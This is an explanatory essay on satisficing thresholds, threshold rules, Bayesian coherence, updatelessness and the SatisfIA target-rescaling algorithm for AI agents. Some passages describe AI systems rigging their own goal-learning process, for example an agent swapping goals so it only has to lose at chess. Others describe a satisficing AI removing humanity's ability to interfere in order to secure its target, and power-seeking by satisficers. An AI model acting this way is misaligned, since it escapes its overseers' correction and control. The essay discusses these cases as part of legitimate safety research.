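An agent finds out that its threshold is too high by trying the options. Their upper confidence bounds fall below the threshold one after another, and the agent can then lower the threshold or search as an optimiser would. A threshold that is only slightly too high may take many trials to recognise, but it also does less harm. In the example with four options, the rule of Shinriki and colleagues with a fixed threshold of 0.81 would give the best option about 92 per cent of the trials. Its regret would grow by about 0.03 per choice, compared with 0.18 for a threshold of 1.0.

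A threshold that is too low produces no such warning. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent settles on the option with an average of 0.6. Its satisficing regret stops growing, but its ordinary regret increases by 0.2 with every choice and reaches about 2,000 after 10,000 choices. The agent has no reason to try the other options again, so it may never learn that one of them averages 0.8. The 2026 adjustment would not help, because it only lowers the threshold.

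Satisficing regret can even make the lower threshold look better. Michel and colleagues proved an upper bound on the satisficing regret of SAT-UCB. For the four options, that bound is about 662 with the threshold at 0.7, but about 58 at 0.5. The lower threshold is easier to meet, and satisficing regret doesn't count what the agent gives up by settling for 0.6.

In the search for a buyer, a threshold that was too high could cause unlimited losses, while one that was too low did limited damage because the agent sold only once. When an agent chooses repeatedly using an algorithm such as SELECT, an unreachable threshold causes little more loss than ordinary optimising, but the loss from a low threshold grows for as long as the agent keeps choosing. An agent with a terminal threshold of 0.5 has lost nothing by its own standard, but if the threshold is instrumental, ordinary regret is the better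 measure.

An agent can discover that its threshold is too low only by trying other options while its current one is still satisfactory, and some of those trials will turn out badly. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest running several agents in parallel with different thresholds. If one agent succeeds with a threshold of 0.7 and another fails with 0.9, the best option's average probably lies in between. Michel and colleagues propose studying thresholds that adapt towards that average, but do not expect this to keep regret constant in every case.

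## Fixing the rule that sets the threshold instead of the number

An agent can decide in advance how its threshold will change in response to evidence. It does this by choosing a threshold rule, which is a function that gives a threshold for each body of evidence the agent might get. The agent chooses the rule once and keeps to it, even when new evidence changes the threshold.

The best single threshold for the seller in the three markets was about 70. If a free report will reveal M, the highest possible offer, before the search starts, the seller can decide today to use a threshold of 63 if M is 81, 80 if M is 100 and 360 if M is 400. This rule avoids the whole loss of about 44 from fixing one number, and a trader can move the seller's threshold only by changing the report.

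### Why the agent keeps to the rule

A threshold rule protects the agent only if the agent still follows it when the evidence arrives. An agent will do so without any effort of resolve if it has a fixed utility for each outcome in each possible world, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before any evidence comes in, it can value a plan as follows:

expected utility of a plan = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(k) × (expected utility of the planned act, given k)

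Here k is a piece of evidence the agent might get, and P(k) is its probability. The act planned for k affects only the term for k, so the best plan contains the best act for each k. When k arrives, the agent compares its acts using the same utilities and conditional probabilities, so it still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start.

The best plan also cannot do worse in every world than another available plan, because the other plan would then have a higher average utility and the agent would have preferred it from the start. Refusing every trade is normally one of the available plans, so a trader cannot design a series of offers that leaves this agent worse off in every world than if it had refused them all. The agent can still be unlucky in some worlds.

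This reasoning assumes that the agent's choice of plan does not affect which evidence it gets. That assumption fails when other people can predict the plan, and the dispute about updatelessness starts with such cases.

### Sure losses from bad updating

A similar result holds for beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, presents David Lewis's proof that a bettor can make a Dutch book against anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule when updating.

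For example, suppose an agent thinks that a market forecast has an even chance of being good, and that the market has an 80 per cent chance of rising if it is. But the agent's updating rule will put the chance of a rise at only 60 per cent after a good forecast. A trader sells it three tickets today, at prices it considers fair:

- for 40, a ticket that pays 100 if the forecast is good and the market rises
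- for 40, a ticket that pays 80 if the forecast is bad
- for 10, a ticket that pays 20 if the forecast is good

If the forecast is good, the trader returns and pays the agent 60 for a promise of 100 if the market rises. The agent considers this fair too, because it now puts the chance of a rise at 60 per cent.

| What happens | Tickets pay | Trader pays for the promise | Agent pays on the promise | Cost of tickets | Agent's result |
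|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecast, market rises | 120 | 60 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Good forecast, market does not rise | 20 | 60 | 0 | 90 | −10 |
| Bad forecast | 80 | – | – | 90 | −10 |

Patrick Maher objected that the agent would foresee this and refuse the tickets. Skyrms answered that refusing does not help. The trader can still return after a good forecast and buy for 60 a promise that the agent, by its present beliefs, values at 80. The agent loses 20 half the time, so its expected loss is still 10.

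A Bayesian agent would ask 80 for the promise, and the trader would make no profit. Bruno de Finetti showed that nobody can make a Dutch book in one round against an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability. Skyrms later proved, in 1987, that anything a bettor can achieve by betting against a Bayesian agent in two rounds can also be achieved by betting today.

The theorem is about beliefs, so it does not protect an agent whose goals change. The agent in the 90/120 loop could have perfect beliefs about the gamble and still pay every fee, because its definition of success keeps changing. To avoid the fees, it also needs the fixed utility.

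Skyrms also denies that rationality always requires this kind of coherence. Odysseus could have made his change of mind fit Bayes' rule by deciding beforehand that the Sirens' song was proof of safe sailing, but the theorem does not imply that he should have. For the same reason, an agent should not adopt a rule that raises its threshold after a sales talk just because it knows the talk will raise it.

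### The 90/120 example with an unknown fact

Suppose the agent with the sure 100 needs the money to repair a roof. The repair costs 120 if the beams are rotten and 90 if they are sound, so the right threshold depends on the condition of the beams, which the agent does not know. The trader again offers the gamble between 140 and 50 for a fee of 1 per exchange.

The agent's utility is 1 if it can pay for the repair and 0 otherwise, with more money as a tie-breaker. If *p* is the probability that the beams are rotten, the sure 100 covers the repair with probability 1 − *p*. The gamble covers it half the time whether or not the beams are rotten, so the agent should buy the gamble only if *p* is above 50 per cent.

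Now suppose *p* starts at 30 per cent, and independent surveyors report one after another, each right 60 per cent of the time. The table compares a Bayesian agent with one that adopts whichever threshold fits the latest report.

| Latest report | Agent that follows the latest report | Bayesian agent's *p* | Bayesian agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Keeps the 100 | 30% | Keeps the 100 |
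| Rotten | Pays 1 for the gamble | 39% | Keeps the 100 |
| Sound | Pays 1 to switch back | 30% | Keeps the 100 |
| Rotten | Pays 1 for the gamble | 39% | Keeps the 100 |
| Sound | Pays 1 to switch back | 30% | Keeps the 100 |

The agent that follows the latest report now has 96, and the Bayesian agent still has 100. The Bayesian agent would buy the gamble only once reports of rotten beams outnumbered reports of sound ones by three, which would raise *p* to 59 per cent.

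Honest evidence can also make a Bayesian agent go back and forth, but rarely by much. The agent's expected future value of *p* must equal its present value. If *p* is 30 per cent, the chance that it ever climbs to 70 per cent is therefore at most 3/7, because a higher chance would pull the average above 30 per cent. The chance of a fall from 70 per cent back to 30 is also at most 3/7. The agent would therefore give ten such swings in a row a probability of at most about one in 5,000, whereas the trader with the two client stories could produce ten swings every time.

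Small movements around 50 per cent are more common. If the trader's offer stays open, the agent can avoid paying for them by waiting for all the reports and then trading at most once.

### What may move the threshold

The Bayesian agent's choice depends on the probability of each world given the evidence, and on the utility of each outcome in each world. Its current holdings limit which outcomes it can reach, but do not change how it ranks them. The order of independent reports does not matter either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one factor per report, and the product is the same in any order.

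The threshold may therefore depend on evidence about the world, but not on what the agent currently holds or the order in which offers arrive. A rule that always puts the threshold 20 above the agent's holdings fails this test, and so does the adjustment formula from Lewin and colleagues, because it gives the latest result the most weight. The trader's two stories are not evidence about the world, so they should not move the threshold.

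An offer can be evidence, like the 105 that showed the market was the richest of the three. Such an offer should raise the threshold whether it comes first or fifth. The order of offers matters only when it carries information, for instance if prices are falling over time. The time left may also affect the threshold, as it did for Simon's seller with three days, because it changes what the agent can still achieve.

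Research on AI systems that learn their goals while pursuing them offers a formal version of this test. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal yields 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

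Suppose that asking the mother also lowers the child's score by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would lead it to score 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's goal and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's, so the child has accepted a certain loss under both goals it might adopt.

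Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's actions cannot change its average final goal. They prove that an agent with such a process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every possible goal. But it can still manipulate the process, as another of their examples shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and its goal is normally a win for the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without changing which side it will play. A win for white and a win for black are still equally likely to become its goal, so the average is unchanged. But the agent now has to lose the game, which is much easier than winning.

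The stronger condition is that the process be "uninfluenceable", meaning the goal depends only on facts about the environment. A threshold that somebody wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago meets this condition, because the agent can find out what it is but can't change it. The condition fails if the threshold is whatever a piece of paper will say in an hour, since the agent can write the number itself.

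### Accepting a high price and rejecting a lower one

A rule that passes the test can still lead to choices that look inconsistent. *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a shopper who pays for each quote, cannot return to earlier ones and uses Bayes' rule to learn about the market. The shopper's reservation price can change after every quote.

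Harstad and Postlewaite (1979), in *Expected Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning*, give Rothschild's example in numbers. Each search costs 0.01, and the shopper knows that either every shop charges 3, or 99 per cent of shops charge 1 and the rest charge 2. If the first quote is 3, there is nothing cheaper to find, so the shopper buys. If the first quote is 2, almost every other shop must charge 1. The shopper turns down the 2 because finding a shop that charges 1 and buying there will cost about 1.01 in all.

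The shopper has not changed its goal, which is to pay as little as possible in total. It learns from each quote which market it is in, and the right reservation price differs between the two markets.

Rothschild found a condition that rules out this pattern. If the shopper's initial beliefs follow a Dirichlet distribution, a shopper that would accept one price would also accept any lower price. With such beliefs, seeing a price makes that price seem more common but does not change the relative chances of the others. Suppose the shopper starts as if it had already seen each of the prices 1, 2 and 3 once. After a quote of 3, it expects the next price to be 1, 2 or 3 with chances of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, for an average of 2.25. After a quote of 2, the chances are 25, 50 and 25 per cent, for an average of 2. Being quoted 2 instead of 3 saves the shopper 1 immediately but lowers the expected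 next price by only 0.25, so a shopper that would accept 3 would also accept 2.

Harstad and Postlewaite show that this condition is not enough for every shopper. The pattern can return if the shopper can choose how much to buy and gives up leisure to search, because the value of that leisure depends on the price.

Rothschild's shopper also becomes more willing to accept high prices as it keeps finding them, and there is a limit to the number of shops it will visit, whatever prices it finds. A seller with a fixed threshold of 80 would search forever in a market where no offer exceeds 60.

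Learning also complicates searches in which the agent can go back to its best earlier offer. Lehrer and Li (2026) explain in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* that a better offer in hand reduces the benefit of searching further, but can also be a sign that the market is rich, which can outweigh the reduction. The best rule is then generally not a simple cutoff. They show that a cutoff becomes optimal again, under fairly mild conditions, if the agent sees an offer's exact value only when it beats the best so far, and otherwise learns only that the offer was no better. By Good's theorem, the agent cannot expect to gain by discarding the exact values of the other offers, but it may accept some loss for a simpler rule.

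### Where a threshold rule can fail

Writing a complete rule can take a lot of work. If each of ten surveyors can report that the beams are rotten, that they are sound, or that the inspection was inconclusive, there are 59,049 possible sequences of reports. A rule that ignores order has to cover only 66 combinations, so the test also makes the rule much shorter. Even so, van Baal notes that Simon thought calculating the best acceptance price would soon exceed what a person can compute. Armstrong and colleagues add that somebody has to define terms carefully in advance. If a system's goal depends on "asking a parent", for example, its designers have to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

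A rule can also do much worse than a fixed number if the agent's initial beliefs rule out the true value. Suppose the seller considers only the values 81, 100 and 400 for M, but M is really 150. Eventually an offer above 100 arrives, and the seller becomes certain that M is 400. It raises its threshold to 360 and searches forever, since no later offer can change that belief. A fixed threshold of 70 would have earned it about 106 on average.

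*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists other problems that can arise when an agent has given the truth zero probability, such as beliefs that oscillate forever. The limit on large swings then no longer holds in practice, because it depends on the agent's own probabilities.

The evidence may also come from an interested party. *Delegated search with hidden information and no monetary transfers* (Bajoori and Wirtz, 2022) models a client who relies on an expert to find a low price. When the expert reports finding no price below the client's threshold, the client becomes more convinced that prices are high and may raise the threshold. Suppose the client thinks cheap and expensive markets equally likely, and an honest expert would fail 20 per cent of the time in a cheap market and 80 per cent in an expensive one. After a reported failure,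 the client should put the chance of an expensive market at 80 per cent. If the expert hides half of all successes, the rates of reported failure rise to 60 and 90 per cent, and the client should put that chance at only 60 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the client knows how often the expert hides a success.

Rothschild's shopper has the same weakness. A shop in the cheap market loses the shopper by charging 2 but could make the sale by charging 3. *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search* (Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak, 2014) therefore models two competing firms that know their common production cost and consider what shoppers will infer from their prices. In some cases, shoppers still accept high prices and reject lower ones, because they can tell that firms with high costs would not have chosen the lower prices. Yet shoppers who are very uncertain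 about costs may do better than if they knew them, because they search more and so force the firms to compete harder.

### The dispute over updatelessness

Some buyers can predict a seller's rule and act on the prediction. Suppose a house is worth 50 to its seller, and a buyer can pay 90. The buyer offers 60 if it predicts that the seller will lower its threshold on hearing a final offer of 60, but offers 90 if it predicts that the seller will refuse anything less than 90. Refusing anything below 90 is therefore the better rule. But if an offer of 60 arrives anyway, a seller that judges only its remaining options prefers 60 to keeping the house.

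Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the seller should refuse. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, the probabilities it had before any evidence, and follows that policy whatever it observes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that choosing whole policies is usually equivalent to updating on the evidence, and does better where the two differ. An agent that chooses policies can always choose to respond to evidence as an updating agent would, and the best policy is sometimes one that an updating agent cannot imitate.

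A sophisticated chooser would accept the 60. It also carries out its plan, since it foresaw that it would accept and never planned to refuse. But such an agent would, if it could, change itself beforehand into one that follows the better policy, as Wei Dai points out about a similar case in the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*.

In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the idea that updateless agents refuse to learn. He says an updateless agent can take in any information and react to it as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but argues that the trade-off between commitment and learning remains, because the agent still has to decide which of its actions should depend on which information. More dependence lets it respond better in some situations, but may also let others exploit it. No rule settles this choice for every set of beliefs,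 and the agent has to make it before learning what would help it choose well.

The house seller faces this trade-off if some buyers really cannot pay more than 60. A seller that refuses anything below 90 gets 90 from the richer buyers, but keeps a house worth 50 when it meets a poorer one. A seller that will accept 60 gets 60 from everyone, because the richer buyers predict that it will accept. Refusing is the better policy only if fewer than 75 per cent of buyers are poorer ones. An updateless seller chooses its policy using its initial estimate of this share, so a badly wrong estimate can lead it to choose the worse policy.

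The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows how an agent can lose money by continuing to use its prior. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which the predictor returns the next week with the same request, based on the same toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so it values the deal as highly as it did the first time. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn".

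An updateless agent also needs a prior that covers everything that might happen. *Embedded Agency* points out that this may be impossible for a realistic agent. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, distinguishes two ways for an agent to respond to a possibility it never considered. A closed-minded agent keeps its old policy, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had and switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior.

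Suppose the house seller has never considered that a buyer might be poor, and plans to refuse anything below 90. An offer of 60 makes it think of the possibility, and it decides that it should have expected 80 per cent of buyers to be poor. If it is open-minded, it now accepts the 60. But a rich buyer who foresees this can offer 60 to make the seller think of poor buyers, and save 30. If the seller is closed-minded, rich buyers cannot exploit it like this, but it also refuses 60 from every poor buyer, even though it values the house at only 50.

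Macé and colleagues prove that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded agent that follows the best policy, even though others can sometimes exploit it. They think a version that gives up the best policy whenever it would be exploitable puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

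## Rescaling a target to what is still achievable

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project on AI agents that use a threshold rule. Under its proposal, designers would give powerful AI systems a range into which some quantity should fall, instead of a function to maximise. For example, an AI system that manages the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP.

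Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, describe the simplest version, in which the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given target. This differs from a threshold in Simon's sense because the agent fails if the expected total is too high as well as if it is too low. An agent that needs at least 10 may still maximize the quantity, but an agent with a target of 10 may do so only if 10 is the most it can achieve.

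An average is a sensible goal for recurring tasks. In one of their examples, a household eats 21 apples a week, likes to keep 5 in reserve and sends a robot shopping weekly. If *x* apples are left, the household sets the robot's target at 21 + (5 − *x*), which is 21 when *x* is 5 and 24 when *x* is 2. The robot brings too many apples some weeks and too few in others, but the errors roughly cancel out. The target changes with the number of apples left so that the household always aims to have 26 after shopping.

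### The algorithm

The agent starts with a model of the world that gives the probability of every result of every action. Working backwards from the end of the task, it computes the lowest and highest expected totals it can still achieve from each situation, and after each action in that situation. It then repeats these steps:

1. Give every action its own target. If the current target is within the action's achievable range, the action gets the same target, and otherwise it gets the nearest end of its range.
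2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between these two actions at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
4. Carry out the chosen action and observe the result.
5. Set a new target at the same relative position in the new achievable range as the action's target had in the action's range.

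If the action's range runs from L to H and its target is E, the target's relative position in the range is λ = (E − L)/(H − L). If the new range runs from L′ to H′, the new target is L′ + λ(H′ − L′), which covers only what the agent has yet to get.

Suppose the robot has a target of 2.5 apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

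| Action | Achievable average | Target for this action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot can average 2.5 by walking with probability 5/6 and buying one pack, and otherwise staying at home. It can also take the bus, which gives an average between 2 and 4. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way through that range, the robot's new target if it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Because the bus is on time only two times out of three, the overall average is again 2.5.

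### How luck changes the target

In an invented example, an agent has a target of 10 and only one action available, after which good and bad luck are equally likely. It can achieve any average from 0 to 32 after good luck and any average from 0 to 8 after bad luck, so its range before acting is 0 to 20 and the target is halfway up. The target has to move because 10 is out of reach after bad luck. The algorithm keeps it halfway up the new range, at 16 after good luck and 4 after bad luck.

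| Rule | Result after good luck | Result after bad luck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the relative position | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Insist on 10 | 10 | 8 at best | 9 |
| Aim for 12 or 8 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The agent promised an average of 10. It keeps this promise by moving the target and breaks it by fixing the number.

As the last row shows, the agent could also keep its promise with much less variation by aiming for 12 or 8. But after bad luck it would have to get as much as possible, which SatisfIA's designs are meant to avoid. Rescaling is also easier to compute, because the agent needs to know only its relative position and the range it now faces, not what it would have done with different luck. The disadvantage of rescaling is that results vary more. A household with a reserve of apples can manage with 16 one week and 4 the next, but a patient who needs 8 doses of a medicine can't manage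 with 4.

The algorithm rescales the target only after an action's outcome is known. While the agent compares possible actions in step 1, the algorithm keeps the target fixed as far as possible. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer illustrate this with an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one apple in total. Under their algorithm, the agent buys exactly one apple, on either day. If the algorithm also rescaled the target when comparing actions, the agent would toss a coin each day and end up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

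*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) instead sets the level for each situation at a weighted average of the overall target and the value of the best available action. The weight on the overall target is zero once the agent's results reach that target, and approaches one when they fall short. With equal weights, an agent with a target of 10 would aim for 21 after good luck. After bad luck it would aim for 9, even though the most it could then get is 8. The rule is meant to make the agent explore more when it is doing badly, not to guarantee a particular average result.

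### The guarantee and its conditions

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the agent's expected total equals its original target if:

- the model predicts the results of actions correctly
- the original target is within the range achievable at the start
- the task has finitely many possible situations, and the agent never returns to one it has left

The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where the agent has nothing left to achieve. At each earlier point, the random choice in step 3 keeps the average equal to the current target. The random outcome of the chosen action doesn't change the average either. Once the action's immediate yield is added, the lower ends of the possible new ranges average to L and the upper ends to H, so targets at the same relative position λ average to L + λ(H − L), which is the action's target E.

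The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If bad luck in the example actually comes three times out of four, the agent still aims for 16 or 4 but averages only 7.

The algorithm has no step for a target that is out of reach from the start. If the robot's target were 7 apples, step 2 would require an action with a target of at least 7, but no action can have a target above 6. A designer could add a rule that lowers the target to 6. The robot would then walk to the market and buy two packs, as a maximiser would. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out that even when the target is achievable, an agent that takes an action whose range does not include the current target behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. They suggest measuring the ranges between two more moderate policies instead of the most extreme ones.

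A target that is achievable at the start stays achievable as long as the model is right, because each new target lies within the new achievable range. The agent can tell before it acts whether a target is achievable, but only because it starts with a complete model. The agents in the bandit experiments had to find out by trial and error.

### Target intervals and room for safety

An agent can meet its target on average and still be unsafe. It could reach any achievable target by choosing at random, at the start, whether to maximise or minimise throughout. With a target of 10 and a range of 0 to 20, it would do each with equal probability. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer warn that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate this way might randomise between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The agent's choice of two actions in step 2 therefore affects safety. In the comments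 on their post, a reader suggested that the agent should draw its options from a "mostly safe" distribution instead of looking for the closest match to the target, and Heitzig agreed with this summary.

A target interval gives the agent more options to choose from. Suppose the target is 9 to 11, which is 45 to 55 per cent of the way up the range from 0 to 20. Rescaling changes the target to 14.4 to 17.6 after good luck and to 3.6 to 4.4 after bad luck. The lower ends average 9 and the upper ends 11, so the expected total is still within the original interval.

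Heitzig and colleagues want this slack because few real tasks require an exact average, and hitting one takes a very precise policy, which may be unusual in ways nobody intended. The slack lets the agent favour actions that score well on general safety criteria, such as changing little in the world. But the agent should not always pick the action with the best safety score, because that score is also imperfect, and an agent that maximises it may exploit its flaws. They prefer an agent that chooses at random, with higher probabilities for safer actions.

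Their own attempts show how hard it is to find good criteria. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A criterion that kept the agent's targets near the middle of the achievable ranges made it harvest six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. A criterion that favoured small daily amounts made it wait four days and then harvest two, six and six. Both criteria led to the extreme actions they were supposed to prevent, mainly because they accounted only for the next step.

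*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The target is a set of acceptable combinations. After each step, the algorithm rescales the position of the set's centre and moves the set there, shrinking it only if it no longer fits into what is achievable.

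Rescaling the target can turn a satisficer into an agent that avoids maximising. In the example with good and bad luck, an agent that wants at least 10 starts with an interval of 10 to 20, centred on 15. After good luck, the centre moves to 24 and the interval becomes 19 to 29. The agent could now get 32 on average, but it avoids doing so because 32 is above the interval. After bad luck, the centre moves to 6 and the interval shrinks to between 4 and 8 to fit what is still achievable.

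### Whether a trader can exploit the agent

This argument is an inference from the algorithm, not a result that Heitzig and colleagues have published. An agent with an exact target does not regard a higher total as better, so it has no reason to pay for an improvement. Suppose it has 100 units of money, cannot get more, and has a target of ending with 97 after all fees. If its model correctly covers the trader's offers, it will end with 97 on average, however many offers it receives, so the trader can take 3 on average but no more.

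However, this agent has to get rid of that 3 to meet its target, whereas the agent with a threshold of 90 was merely indifferent to giving away its surplus. An interval of 97 to 100 would let it keep everything. A target that covers only apples has a worse problem, because nothing limits what the agent will pay for them. A set of acceptable combinations that includes a spending limit, as in the fruit example, solves this.

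A trader who can corrupt the agent's model has much more power. Suppose the agent's target is 10 in a range of 0 to 20, and it holds an asset worth 10. Whenever its model changes, the agent recomputes the range and keeps the target at the same relative position. The trader falsely reports that an opportunity worth 40 is coming up. The range becomes 0 to 40 and the target becomes 20, so the agent pays 1 to exchange its asset for one worth 20. The trader then withdraws the report, the target falls back to 10, and the agent pays 1 to switch back. If the agent's target is an interval wide enough to absorb the fees, the trader can repeat this several times.

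In the published algorithm, the model stays the same throughout a task, so a story alone cannot change the ranges. But false observations could still mislead the agent about which situation it is in. Real luck does not cause this problem, because the ranges of 0 to 32 and 0 to 8 average out to the 0 to 20 that the agent expected, while the ranges implied by a trader's reports need not. Rescaling is therefore safe from this kind of pump only if the agent learns what is achievable from sources that the trader does not control.

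The agent also needs to remember how it got where it is. A robot that walked to the market may have a target of 3 apples, while one that came by bus has a target of 3.75, even though both face the same choice. Gustafsson would object that only the options still open should matter. But the robot that came by bus has to buy more to make up for the times when the bus is late, and it can achieve the average it aimed for only if it sticks to this plan.

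### Objections from readers

One reader of the project's posts argued that the danger comes from conflicting goals rather than maximisation. An AI system with a goal of making only a few trillion paperclips might still remove humanity's ability to interfere, as the surest way to reach that goal. The reader also cited arguments by the AI researcher Alex Turner that satisficers tend to seek power too.

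Heitzig replied that a target-based design may be necessary for safety but is not a complete plan. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and said a system should reject a task like the paperclip one, perhaps because a human jury has to approve its plans. Heitzig also said Turner's argument about power-seeking seems to assume an agent that picks at random among all policies that are good enough. The project's agents would instead use explicit safety criteria, possibly including limits on how much power they acquire.

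This answers the argument about random choice, but it makes the agent's safety depend on the criteria, and the simple criteria failed even in the apple harvest. The guarantee does not help with the paperclips either, because a few trillion may well be an achievable target, and the theorem covers only the average number produced, not how the agent produces them.

### Tests and later work

Tests of the design have so far mostly examined how much computation it needs. The achievable results for a single quantity form a range with two ends, but those for several quantities don't, so Dima and colleagues use a few reference policies to mark out part of them. For two quantities, three policies form the corners of a triangle. They simulated random tasks with ten steps, two actions at each step and two possible results of each action, with 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to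 eight. The average number of policies the algorithm had to try stayed below one more than twice the number of quantities, which is 17 for eight quantities.

They also showed a single run in which an agent made ten moves on a five-by-five grid with two quantities to control. The agent's target set shrank smoothly to a point inside the original set. They report that preliminary experiments with one quantity suggest an agent could learn the reference policies instead of computing them from a complete model. None of these tests involved a trader or a corrupted model.

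Heitzig last posted about target-based designs in July 2024 and has since worked on a different goal for AI systems. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that increases people's power, measured roughly by how many different goals they could reach. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has three bits of power, since 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. To limit the harm from over-optimisation, the agent maximises this measure only "softly", meaning it usually picks better actions but not always the best one. This design still departs from SatisfIA's original position that powerful AI systems should not pursue any such function.

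*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of a revised measure from axioms and leaves its empirical validation to a companion paper. The newer agents aim to increase human power rather than reach a set amount of it, so this work does not test whether rescaling a target works outside small simulations.

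## Escape clauses and limits on revision

A complete threshold rule can take a lot of work to write, and Heitzig's agents need a full model of their task before they can rescale a target. It is simpler to keep one number and name in advance the few conditions, called escape clauses, under which it may change. Economists have studied a similar compromise in household saving and government budgets, where a rule is set in advance for a decision-maker who will later know more but may also be tempted.

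### A better-informed but tempted later self

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model a person who divides a sum of money between spending now and saving for later. Just before choosing, the person learns how urgent their present needs are. At that moment they maximise:

θ × U(spending) + β × W(savings)

Here U and W are the utilities of spending and saving, θ is the urgency of present needs, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures temptation, with a lower β meaning that the person gives less weight to the future. The earlier self, who sets the rules, agrees that θ matters but would set β at 1. The earlier self does not know θ in advance and no outsider can observe it, so a contract cannot prescribe the right amount for each θ. The earlier self can only remove some of the later self's options.

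If the person has 100, both utilities are logarithmic, β is 0.8, and θ is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, the best restriction is a minimum savings level of 44.4.

| Urgency of present needs (θ) | Savings the earlier self would want | Savings the later self would choose freely | Savings with a minimum of 44.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
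| 1.5 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 44.4 |

The minimum binds whenever θ is above 1. Urgency in those cases averages 1.25, and at that level the earlier self would want to save 44.4. In the most urgent cases, the person has to save more than even the earlier self would like.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best restriction always includes a minimum savings level if θ has an upper limit. A tempted person with an urgency of 1.2 chooses as an untempted person would at 1.5, because 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. Above 1.2, the later self wants to spend more than any possible need could justify, so the earlier self has no reason to let it choose. The best restriction starts somewhat below that point, at 1 in the example. If θ has no upper limit, complete freedom can be best.

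A minimum is the whole of the best restriction if and only if higher urgency does not become unlikely too quickly. For a smooth probability density f, the condition is:

θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

The condition has to hold only for the values of θ at which the person is still free to choose. With β at 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, so the density may fall by at most about 6 per cent when θ rises by 1 per cent. If it falls faster, the earlier self can do better by also banning some range of savings above the minimum. People who would have chosen an amount in that range must then save either more or less. When the density falls steeply, most of them are near the less urgent end, so they save more.

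Stronger temptation requires a higher minimum. The minimum rises to 48.3 when β is 0.6 and to 50 when β is 0.5, at which point the later self has no worthwhile choice left. The person can enforce any of these minimums by putting the money in an account they cannot touch until later.

A few widely spaced options can sometimes work better than a minimum. Suppose θ can only be 0.5 or 1.5. The earlier self can then offer two plans, saving 66.7 or 40. With β at 0.8, a person whose needs are not urgent is tempted to spend a little more, but not enough to prefer saving only 40. Each person therefore picks the plan the earlier self would want, and nobody has to check how urgent their needs are.

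### Checking the claim

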